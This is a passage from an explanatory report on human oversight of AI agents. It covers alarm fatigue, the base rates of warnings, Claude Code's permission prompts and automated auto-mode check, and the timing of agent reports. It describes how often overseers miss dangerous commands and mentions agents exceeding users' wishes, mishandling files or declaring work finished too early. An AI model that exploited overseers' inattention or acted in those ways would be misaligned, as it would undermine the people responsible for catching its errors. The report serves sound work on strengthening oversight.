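A common compromise is to send the overseer only signals and let them look up status when they want it. Kirmayr and colleagues describe Cursor, an AI programming tool, as working almost silently until it finishes, with details on demand. This saves attention, but the status helps only if someone looks at it in time. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that plans a holiday and emails hotels to negotiate prices before it books. The user can stop a clumsy negotiation only if they see it while it is happening.

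Bainbridge thought an operator won't watch a display if the computer control behind it is very unlikely to fail. This is her judgement and she gives no count, but it fits the research on attention that she cites. On Deep Space 1, even people who wanted to look at the summaries had difficulty. The tools for examining them were at first only on the beacon team's workstation, and the wider flight team had no easy access to the data during the main mission. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest letting users expand a step to see more detail, but none of their participants explicitly asked for this and the study didn't test it.

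Status that people have to look up is therefore an unreliable way to discover a problem. It is more useful to someone who already has a reason to look, and Deep Space 1 was designed on that principle. The tone gave people that reason, and the summary was ready when they made contact. The database agent could likewise attach a short summary to any warning, listing which tables it has copied, what it has changed and what the engineer can still undo. Reading that at 3 a.m., she would catch up on the run far faster than if she had to start from the log.

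The warning still has to reach the engineer. DeCoste and colleagues imagined an automatic system that would work through a list of team members until one acknowledged the tone. With such a list, the agent could call a colleague if the engineer's phone had run out of battery.

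## How do needless messages weaken attention to real warnings?

An engineer can get a warning on her phone at 3 a.m., see that it comes from the agent, and go back to sleep. This is usually called alarm fatigue, which is when people respond more slowly or less often to warnings after receiving many that needed no action. The term covers at least four processes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

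| Process | How the engineer misses a warning that the new disk is filling up | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | The last nine disk warnings were wrong, so she assumes this one is too | Fewer wrong warnings |
| Habituation | She has seen the same accurate line about disk space every half hour and no longer takes it in | Fewer repeats |
| Loss of vigilance | She has watched a quiet screen for two hours and her attention has drifted | Shorter watches |
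| Burial | The warning is the 41st of 60 messages that she reads over breakfast | Fewer messages, with warnings at the top |

An ignored warning looks the same whichever process led people to ignore it, so many studies can't tell the processes apart. People can also lose vigilance without needless messages. In the research Bainbridge cites, their attention faded because very little was happening.

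### True but useless

A false alarm warns of a problem that doesn't exist, while a nuisance message is true but gives the reader nothing to do and no reason to change her mind.

Hospital monitors produce many needless alarms along with real warnings. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for a month. Nurses with research training then judged 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing his teeth, for example, can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm. Many of the true alarms were of no use either. Apart from one patient's alarms, whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the lower chambers of the heart. Only 12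 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, all of them life-threatening. Guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for shorter episodes.

Staff can also set off alarms themselves. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* gives figures from Lawless, who had the staff of a children's intensive care unit log 2,176 alarms in a week. Of these, 68% were false, 26% came from something the staff were doing at the time, and 5% led to a change in treatment. The database agent would produce a staff-caused alarm if the engineer restarted the payment program herself and the agent notified her that it had stopped.

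Most of an agent's status updates are true, but an engineer who has received 200 messages like "Copying table 31 of 48" still has a reason not to open the next one. The only way to reduce these messages is to change what the agent sends, because a more accurate agent would send just as many.

An agent can also turn false alarms into nuisance messages by hedging. If it sends "The copy may be incomplete" after copying each table, the message is never quite false, but the engineer learns as little from it as from repeated false alarms.

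### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose a program checks each of the agent's steps and warns the engineer about dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are dangerous. The program catches 95% of those, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe steps. The engineer receives 95 real warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of the warnings are real.

The program is good at its job, but safe steps outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces many false flags. Reducing that percentage therefore helps far more than catching the last few dangerous steps.

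| Dangerous steps caught | Safe steps flagged | Real warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5 |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 66% | 5 |
| 76% | 0.5% | 76 | about 50 | 61% | 24 |

Achieving the results in the third row requires a better program. The last row shows what happens if someone only raises the threshold, the amount of evidence the original program needs before it gives a warning. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this, treats the threshold separately from how well a detector distinguishes between two groups. If the program's danger scores for safe and dangerous steps follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cut false flags to 0.5% also lowers the share of dangers caught to about 76%. The engineer gets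 far fewer warnings, but the program misses 24 dangerous steps instead of 5.

The share of warnings that are real also falls as the agent gets safer. If only one step in 1,000 is dangerous, about 2% of the original program's warnings are real, even though the program hasn't changed. The absence of a warning is much more informative. Even at the original danger rate of 1%, only about one unflagged step in 1,900 is dangerous.

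A program whose warnings are usually false can still be worth having. If each warning takes five minutes to deal with, a real one saves 120 minutes, and 16% are real, then the average warning saves about 19 minutes, which is more than the five spent on it. But this is true only if the engineer keeps responding to every warning.

### Responding to some of the alarms

People often stop responding to warnings after false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites Breznitz (1984) for the effect and summarises several later experiments. In one by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

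In a study by Bliss and two colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. Only about 10% took an all-or-nothing approach.

When people can't tell which alarms are true, responding only as often as alarms tend to be true, called probability matching, is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 16% of warnings were real, an engineer who responded to a random 16% of them would ignore 84% of the real ones.

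Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, using a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did arithmetic to order supplies while containers passed through an automatic quality check. The check gave each container a green light or a red alarm, and the student decided whether to send the container back for reworking. The check caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%.

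When 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the session, but they responded to nearly all when 70% or more were true. Among the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost every alarm.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this experiment. The students could not inspect a container, and they lost as many points for reworking a good one as for passing a faulty one. If most alarms were false, they scored best by ignoring them all, which also left more time for the arithmetic. An engineer who ignores an agent that is often wrong may be reasoning the same way, although for her a missed warning could be far worse than an unnecessary check.

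### A quick check

The second experiment let 80 people check each container before deciding. They opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for an image that showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. But the checks took time from the other task. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, people placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

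Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made little difference, but giving people a third task had more effect. When 10% of alarms were true, participants with the third task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

An agent's warnings should therefore be quick to check. With a warning like "The copy may be incomplete," the engineer has to compare the databases herself, which she may not do at 3 a.m. If the message gives the number of customers in each database and a link to the query that counted them, she can check it in less than a minute. But evidence that the agent selects may repeat the agent's mistake, whereas the image in the experiment was always accurate.

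### Relying on silence

False alarms might also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing when no alert comes. The engineer complies if she gets up when her phone buzzes, and relies on the agent if she sleeps when it doesn't. In the original form of Meyer's theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and missed problems reduce only reliance.

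*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The student had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in only 48 of 80 trials. One caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told each group which kind of error to expect.

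The students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Those with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds, and those whose alarm often missed failures took about the same time (0.37). Even the students with no alarm were faster than the false-alarm group, taking 0.91 seconds to report failures in the corresponding trials. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before responding.

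The false alarms also reduced reliance. Students in that group kept the joystick target in place less well than those with a perfect alarm, even in trials where the gauge was normal and the alarm stayed silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they didn't need to watch the gauge when the alarm was silent, but they apparently watched it anyway. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had tracked people's eye movements in simulated drone flights in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found that many false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges there too. Dixon and colleagues consider that experiment too small to support a strong claim.

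The cause is uncertain. A false alarm is more noticeable than a missed failure, so it may damage trust in the whole system. But the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, while the group with missed failures heard eight, so the interruptions alone may have disturbed the first group's work.

Other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues found that people relied on the green light whether false alarms were common or rare. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots who received more false alerts about nearby aircraft complied with them less and did better at their flying task. The results may differ because people who stop responding to false alarms have more time for their other work than people who keep double-checking them.

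If an agent's false alarms have made an engineer uneasy, she may log in during the night to double-check even when it hasn't contacted her. She would then lose much of the benefit of an agent that contacts her only about problems.

### Hospitals

Drew and colleagues studied five intensive care units, where 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

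A few sources produced many of these alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of all the heart-rhythm alarms that the nurses judged, largely because the signal was too weak for the monitor to read reliably. Another patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat with a rate of about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's limit was 130. That patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Staff could have raised the limit and turned the alarm for the known condition into a silent message, but didn't. An agent could cause the same problem by reporting every reconnection on an unreliable network. The engineer could stop most of those messages by changing one setting.

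Many alarms were also brief. In the cardiac unit, 91% of 6,196 alarms about a possible shortage of blood to the heart ended within a minute, but doctors treat the change that triggers such an alarm as a sign of the condition only if it lasts at least a minute. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before each alarm would prevent many of these, but would also delay the real ones. An agent whose connection drops for ten seconds can usually wait before reporting it.

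These counts don't show how alarms change what nurses do. Drew and colleagues describe a death reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. No one on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. A single case can't establish that earlier alarms caused the staff to miss these.

Evidence about behaviour comes from written alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Their software showed them more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, usually as they opened a patient's record. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one the same clinician had already seen for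 the same patient that year.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders to test for habituation, which should make acceptance start high and then fall. Only a flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season.

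The results fit burial better than habituation, but they come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians may also reject a repeated reminder because they had a good reason to reject it the first time. They overrode repeats 88% of the time when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

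The earlier findings that Ancker and colleagues review are mixed. Clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like habituation. But a review of many hospital systems found no link between the number of alerts and the share that staff overrode. At another hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts. If they had been overriding nearly all of the irrelevant ones, the rate would have fallen even if they treated the rest exactly as before.

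A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found that alerts had mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms. Similarly, an engineer who mutes an AI agent to avoid needless messages misses its real warnings.

Asking people whether they are tired of alerts may not reveal that they have stopped paying attention to them. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". An engineer who has stopped reading an agent's messages might also say they don't bother her.

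### Air traffic controllers

The best-known field study that looked for a cry-wolf effect and found none was done in American air traffic control. Software alerts controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some collisions. In the conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and colleagues examined radar records around 497 alerts at five control centres. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long this took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

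Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts didn't ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly, and their aircraft didn't fly too close to each other more often. Many controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding suggests that controllers keep responding to alerts because they watch the traffic on radar throughout their shift. They have often already seen what the alert is about, and they can check it at a glance. Manzey and colleagues' participants also kept responding to unreliable alarms when they could check them quickly. The sleeping engineer cannot see the work, so the controllers' good record is little evidence of how she would respond.

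The false alert rate was also moderate. More than half of the alerts were true, well above the 39% at which Getty and colleagues still saw quick responses. In a West African control centre, by contrast, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The American result may not hold for alerts that unreliable. The American study also compared only five centres, and those with more false alerts may have differed in traffic or staffing.

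Another American study gives a higher figure because it counts something else. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded. This is a sensible way to find alerts controllers don't need, but it can't show whether controllers have begun to ignore alerts they do need, because in both cases they don't respond.

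### From tones to written messages

The base-rate arithmetic applies to written warnings as well as sounds. Learned distrust probably does too, because it depends on how often warnings turn out to be true. Ancker and colleagues likewise see clinicians' responses to written alerts as similar to people's responses to sounds and lights.

Some of the laboratory results depend more than others on the form of the alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, every alarm was a voice saying "one", so students couldn't tell from the alarm itself whether a failure was real. If a written message says that 40,000 customers are missing, the engineer can see at once that this matters more than a slow table. She loses that advantage if the agent begins every message with "Important". Sounds also interrupt people when they occur, which may explain part of the lost reliance in that experiment. Messages that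 wait in a conversation until she opens it don't interrupt her.

But unread messages accumulate, while an alarm tone ends in seconds, so a warning is more easily buried among written messages. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues that is closer to an agent's messages than any alarm study. It sent people public health messages by email, fax or text. For each additional message a week, the odds that a recipient remembered what a message had said fell by 41%. Someone with a 50% chance of remembering would have a 37% chance after one extra weekly message. The trial measured memory, however, and people may act on a message and then forget it.

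Hospital reminders are identical each time, whereas an agent can word the same update in many ways. The varied wording might keep the engineer's attention, or it might just make repeats harder to recognise and skip. The studies here don't test this.

They also don't show whether needless messages of one kind weaken attention to warnings of another. This matters for agents because most of their needless messages are progress reports, not false warnings. The clinicians who received more drug alerts were more likely to accept reminders about recommended care. Ancker and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suspect that something about the patients explains it, such as how many medicines they were taking. If people respond to different kinds of message separately, the agent could put its progress reports on a page and send only warnings to the engineer's phone. She would then have fewer messages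 to sort through, but the checking program would still send her 495 false warnings along with the 95 real ones.

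## How closely do people read what AI agents send them?

The alarm research suggests that an overseer who receives one harmless request after another will stop reading them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 1,053 people supervising an AI agent, and most approved a clearly dangerous command. The company was justifying a change to its product at the time, so the result needs more checking than usual. Independent studies, which are much smaller, suggest that inattention is only part of the problem, because people who read carefully also miss errors.

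### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can stop before an action and show a permission prompt asking the user to approve that one action. In "auto mode", an automated check reviews the actions instead and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches.

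A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

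Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and readers can work out the other figures by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

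The testers caught few of the commands that the software check missed. They refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. If the database agent's 60th request of the evening is to delete the original database, the engineer may approve it without reading it carefully.

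### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the study while making auto mode the default for many of its customers, and it had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small choices in the analysis to explain, but the test suited the check, which Anthropic built to block clearly dangerous commands. Real cases can be less clear. Anthropic's earlier engineering report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

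A high block rate also means little without the rate of needless blocks. In the earlier report, 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff were blocked needlessly.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a deletion in a practice project, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands on systems they care about.

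The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report randomizing how many prompts came before it. Testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts than testers who read them. If 17% of testers read every prompt, the rest read none, and the non-readers were four times as likely to reach 50 prompts, refusals would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone's attention declining. A fourfold difference is large, so declining attention may well explain part of the fall. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing whether each tester gets the dangerous command as the fifth prompt or the sixtieth.

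Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Despite all of these objections, an approval given in a stream of routine prompts is weak evidence that the person has judged the action. The study doesn't show that people can't judge it. Anthropic concedes in its earlier report that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include moving a shop's customer database.

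In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that auto mode's check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting deliberate attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even if nobody reads what the agents send.

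### Getting rid of the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless.

Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for the most general kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off. In a small independent study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

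*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve actions repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt might show a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do, so reading the prompt carefully wouldn't have helped.

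### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

This suggests that people pay more attention to larger, meaningful units of work. The engineer can compare a plan to move the database with what she wants, and one objection can prevent many wrong steps. A command to copy table 31 gives her almost nothing to object to. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrate their supervision in the planning stage to reduce the work later. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who drafted plans with their agents and went back and forth over the details.

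But the two rejection rates don't prove that people read plans more closely. A plan contains many choices that reasonable people might dispute, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a better version. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, someone who read both perfectly would match Anthropic's figures. Plans are probably also rarer than permission prompts, so people have had less time to tire of them, and users who ask for a plan may be more careful. Plans also contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that they are among the most informative things people approve, while most approval prompts in use show a single raw command.

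A fairer test would give all participants the same mistake to catch. Half would review a plan that deletes the old database before checking the copy, and the other half would get a separate permission prompt for the same premature deletion. Comparing how many people in each group objected would show whether reviewing a whole plan helps people catch the mistake.

Reading a plan carefully protects the overseer only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan and skipped much of the work itself. An engineer who did this would miss anything the agent did overnight that wasn't in the plan.

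### Approving less and interrupting more

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or the user interrupts it.

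Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every action to stepping in when something needs correcting. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that these users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions had nearly doubled, but users still left 91% of turns alone, and nobody knows how many of those turns needed an interruption.

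Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve actions by hand partly because that was the default setting. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. An interruption doesn't always show that someone was reading, because a user can notice that an agent is stuck without reading its output. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but in another 17% they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

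Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and even at the start of 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. The figures therefore mostly describe people who could easily have been at the keyboard, and are little evidence of how people supervise a run that lasts all night. People may also supervise harder work less closely. When Anthropic looked at how other companies' software uses Claude, it estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was.

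### Reading carefully and still missing the error

An overseer can read every word of a request and still lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Later the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the full invoice records.

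In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and the full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
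| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people who saw the arranged version approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also found both fuller displays much more demanding than the short description. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an overseer who rarely sees an unsafe request.

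*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it guessed. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

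The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summary types. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. A summary of the database move could mislead the engineer in the same way. "Copied the tables, compared them, ran the tests" looks reasonable even if the agent compared the old database with itself.

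For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, linking each one to the evidence in the agent's record. Participants who correctly identified an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% versus 73%). But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, so clicking without reading is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

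Better displays seem to help people find facts. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done, and their accuracy rose from 80% with an ordinary dashboard to 93% with a new interface. But they knew what to look for, and an overseer checking for mistakes usually doesn't.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents work. They reviewed the result afterwards, often saving effort by skimming it or trusting it if the tests passed. Some relied on the agent most when they knew least about the subject. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues depended on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards than work done overnight.

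### Testing the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. According to the paper, people who delegate work lose track of it, as Bainbridge described, and also practise it less and become less able to recognise mistakes. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of it about using AI or automation in general, and it reports no experiment on people who supervise agents.

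They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when training an agent, tired overseers may end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim.

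Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person. Repeating it over weeks with the same people would show whether each person's attention was declining, and would avoid comparing people who click through quickly with people who read slowly. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that employers could use such data to judge staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

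The furniture shop could easily run this test. Once a month, its software could show the engineer a request to delete the live customer database, with the deletion disabled. If she approved it, the shop would know not to rely on her approval of the real request. It could then require a second person's agreement or keep the old database for another week.

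## Should an agent report at intervals, at task boundaries or when something happens?

People supervising an agent refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more other prompts, so an agent that stops less often may get more careful answers. With fewer reports, the timing of each one matters more. An agent can report at fixed intervals, when a specified event occurs, or at a task boundary, when it has finished one part of the work and not yet started the next.

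### One run under three schedules

Suppose the engineer has the agent rehearse the database move on a test server. The rehearsal runs from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., while she writes other software. The agent copies the tables until 1:00, compares the copy with the original until 1:45, changes the settings of the programs that read the database until 3:10, and then runs the tests.

At 10:40 the copying starts slowing the shop's website, and the agent notices. From 11:10 the agent also swaps the day and the month in delivery dates, so 3 April becomes 4 March. It doesn't notice this, because it misreads the original dates in the same way when it compares them with the copies. Every report includes ten recently copied orders, and the engineer looks at them closely enough to spot a wrong date.

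| | Every hour | At boundaries | On events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 11:00, 12:00, 1:00, 2:00, 3:00, 4:00 | 1:00, 1:45, 3:10, 4:00 | 10:40, 4:00 |
| She learns of the slow website | After 20 minutes | After 2 hours 20 minutes | At once |
| She learns of the swapped dates | After 50 minutes | After 1 hour 50 minutes | After 4 hours 50 minutes |

With event-triggered reports, the engineer learns about the slow website soonest but about the problem with the dates latest. By the time she sees the dates at four o'clock, the agent has spent three hours comparing, connecting and testing a faulty copy. Reports at task boundaries are slower than hourly ones for both faults, so their advantages must be something other than speed.

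### Waiting for a boundary

One advantage of reporting at task boundaries is that the engineer can test a finished result. At noon the copy has far fewer customers than the original, but she can't tell whether any have been lost because the agent is still copying. At 1:00, when the agent has finished, the same difference would mean that customers are missing.

Questions are also easier to answer at a boundary. If the agent asks at noon whether to leave out cancelled orders, the engineer has to find out which orders it has already copied and whether any finished table refers to them. At 1:00, when the stage is complete, she can decide what to do with the whole set. A complete stage also gives her something to object to, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands.

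Changing course also wastes the least work at a task boundary. At 1:00 no other program depends on the new copy, so the agent can correct the dates and continue. An hour later it would also have to check the settings it had changed in the meantime. Stopping it at noon would save an hour of faulty copying, but might leave one table half in the old format and half in the new.

These advantages depend on where the boundaries are. The engineer can set them in her instructions, or the agent can propose them. If the agent also decides when it has reached one, it may declare a stage complete too early. One professional whom Petridis and colleagues interviewed expected an AI to take "the easiest possible route" and stop before the task was done. The engineer can guard against this by defining the boundary as a result that ordinary software can check. "All 48 tables have the same number of rows on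 both servers" is harder to declare prematurely than "copying finished", although matching row counts wouldn't reveal the swapped dates.

Stages also vary in length. The rehearsal's stages last 180, 45, 85 and 50 minutes. A hidden fault that begins at a random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the 180-minute stage, and the engineer would wait 61 minutes on average for the next report. Four evenly spaced reports would cut the average to 45 minutes.

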